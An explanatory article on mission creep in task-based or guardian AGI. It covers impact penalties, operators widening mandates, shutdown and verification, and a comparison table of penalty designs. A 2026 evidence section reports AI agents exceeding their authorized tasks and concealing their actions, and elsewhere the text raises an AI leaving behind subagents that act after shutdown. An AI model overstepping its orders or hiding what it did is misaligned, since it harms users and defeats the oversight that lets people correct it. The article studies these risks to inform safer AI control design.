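Mission creep can come from the AI's operators giving it new orders, as well as from the AI's own calculations. Arbital describes this as the obvious disadvantage of a task-based AGI. People developing a sovereign face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others, but users of a task-based AGI face it for as long as they use the system, which the article calls "ongoing moral hazard."

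The temptation to expand the AI's task would probably be strongest just after a successful pivotal act. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it. An act that disabled every rival project would also remove those who could have resisted the winner. The operators might next order the AI to stop anyone from reversing the act, which sounds like part of the original task, and then to weaken a government that planned to reverse it.

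A penalty on the AI's plans may not restrain mission creep. If every order comes with a new impact budget of 50 units, the AI will accept five orders of 40 units each, for a total of 200. If a single budget of 50 covered all orders, the AI would refuse the second, because it would bring the total to 80. But it would also refuse a justified second act if the first one failed. Operators who can set the budget can also raise it, so the penalty helps against them only if someone else controls the budget or the AI refuses orders that would change it.

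Measures to prevent mission creep by the AI can give its operators more chances to expand the mission themselves. If people order the policing one month at a time, the AI has less freedom to reinterpret its mandate, but the operators have 120 chances in ten years to add something for their own benefit. A single fixed, open-ended mandate would give them far fewer chances, but nobody could easily correct the AI's interpretation of it. To reduce one kind of creep without increasing the other, designers could require several independent institutions to approve any new kind of order, while letting any one of them end the policing.

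Rivals would have good reason to worry about the operators. In another online exchange, a critic expected, like Critch, that planning a pivotal act would make developers race harder, because everyone would know there was only one chance and nobody would trust the winner to perform the act correctly or to stop after that. A supporter of pivotal acts replied that if the idea became widely accepted, most developers might cooperate and compete only with the few who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. The supporter added that regulation strict enough to stop people from training AI across many home computers would also be authoritarian, and the critic agreed.

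Goertzel addressed a similar worry, that the builders of an AI Nanny would secretly make it obey them alone. He answered that this would put them in danger, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But people could suspect the builders even if no password existed, so this threat gives them little reason not to create one. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is more useful because it would let outsiders check what the builders had done, whether the AI was meant for one act or for two centuries of policing.

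### Whether finishing and shutting down prevents creep

An AI that has finished its task and shut down can't reinterpret its mandate or use a new budget. This is the main reason to expect less mission creep from a decisive intervention than from continual policing. It is a good reason, but it depends on several conditions that a decisive intervention may not meet.

The order has to be bounded, like "disable these 200 computing centers", and the AI has to recognize when it has finished. The result also has to last without the AI until people have a permanent solution. If the result needs maintenance, either the AI stays on to maintain it or people have to take over the policing. The AI also must not leave behind subagents that keep acting after it shuts down.

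Shutting down the AI restrains its operators only if they can't easily restart it. If there is a 5% chance each year that they decide to use it again, the chance that they do so within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If deleting the AI, its copies and the special equipment it used reduces the yearly chance to 0.5%, the ten-year chance falls to about 5%. But deletion leaves people without the AI if its work fails early. They could instead lock away one copy and require several governments to agree before anyone used it, though those governments could then expand the AI's mission themselves.

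Outsiders also need a way to verify the shutdown. A company can show inspectors a switched-off computer, but it can't as easily prove that no copy of the tool exists elsewhere. If rivals don't believe that the tool is gone, they will prepare for a second intervention, and their preparations may persuade the operators that they need one.

If all these conditions hold, finishing and shutting down prevents creep by the AI and greatly reduces creep by its operators. If they fail, the decisive intervention may be worse than policing, because the operators keep an AI that has already shown it can overpower the world. People can also apply some of the same protections to policing by giving the AI a fixed list of permitted interventions, making its authority lapse unless they renew it, and having reviewers compare its activities with the original mandate instead of last month's report. The income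 tax shows that an expiry date achieves little by itself if renewal becomes routine.

### Evidence from 2026

Current AI agents sometimes exceed their authority within a single task. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the unreleased model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes judged an action to be out of scope and took it anyway, though in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study in which agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can* reports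 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 incidents outside the laboratory in which agents acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. None of these reports is about a guardian AI with an impact penalty, and overstepping in one task is different from the gradual widening of a mandate over years, but they show that developers can't assume an AI will stay within its orders just because it understands them.

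### What each penalty design opens and closes

The designs from earlier sections discourage different kinds of creep by the AI:

| Penalty design | Creep it discourages | Creep it permits or encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum over a long epoch | Prolonging the policing or adding interventions | Enlarging a decisive intervention so that it lasts, or pacifying the world early |
| Short epochs with a new budget each time | Any act too large for one epoch's budget | Policing that continues and expands from one epoch to the next |
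| Sum of squares | Enlarging a decisive intervention | Many gentle interventions against ever slighter threats |
| Fixed charge per intervention | Pursuing trivial threats | Doing more in each intervention than the threat requires |
| Limit on each action | Widening in one sudden step | Widening through many small steps |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Taking new powers | Keeping old powers, which add nothing further |
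| Initial-inaction baseline | Keeping powers for a long time | Late extensions, and undoing protection that should last |
| Counting only losses | Taking options away from the future | Gaining power that leaves those options open |

Designers can combine a fixed penalty for each intervention with an initial-inaction baseline, which would discourage the AI both from pursuing trivial threats and from keeping powers between interventions. But if doing nothing would have led to catastrophe, extending the AI's monitoring further may hardly change the measured distance from that baseline. Designers could instead compare the AI's activities with a written list of what the original mandate permits. That would detect changes in the purpose of those activities as well as their scale, but people would have to decide in advance which new dangers the AI may respond to.

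No design in the table prevents the operators from giving a new order. A plain sum discourages an AI from extending its own policing, but operators who restart the count with each order can extend the policing as often as they like.
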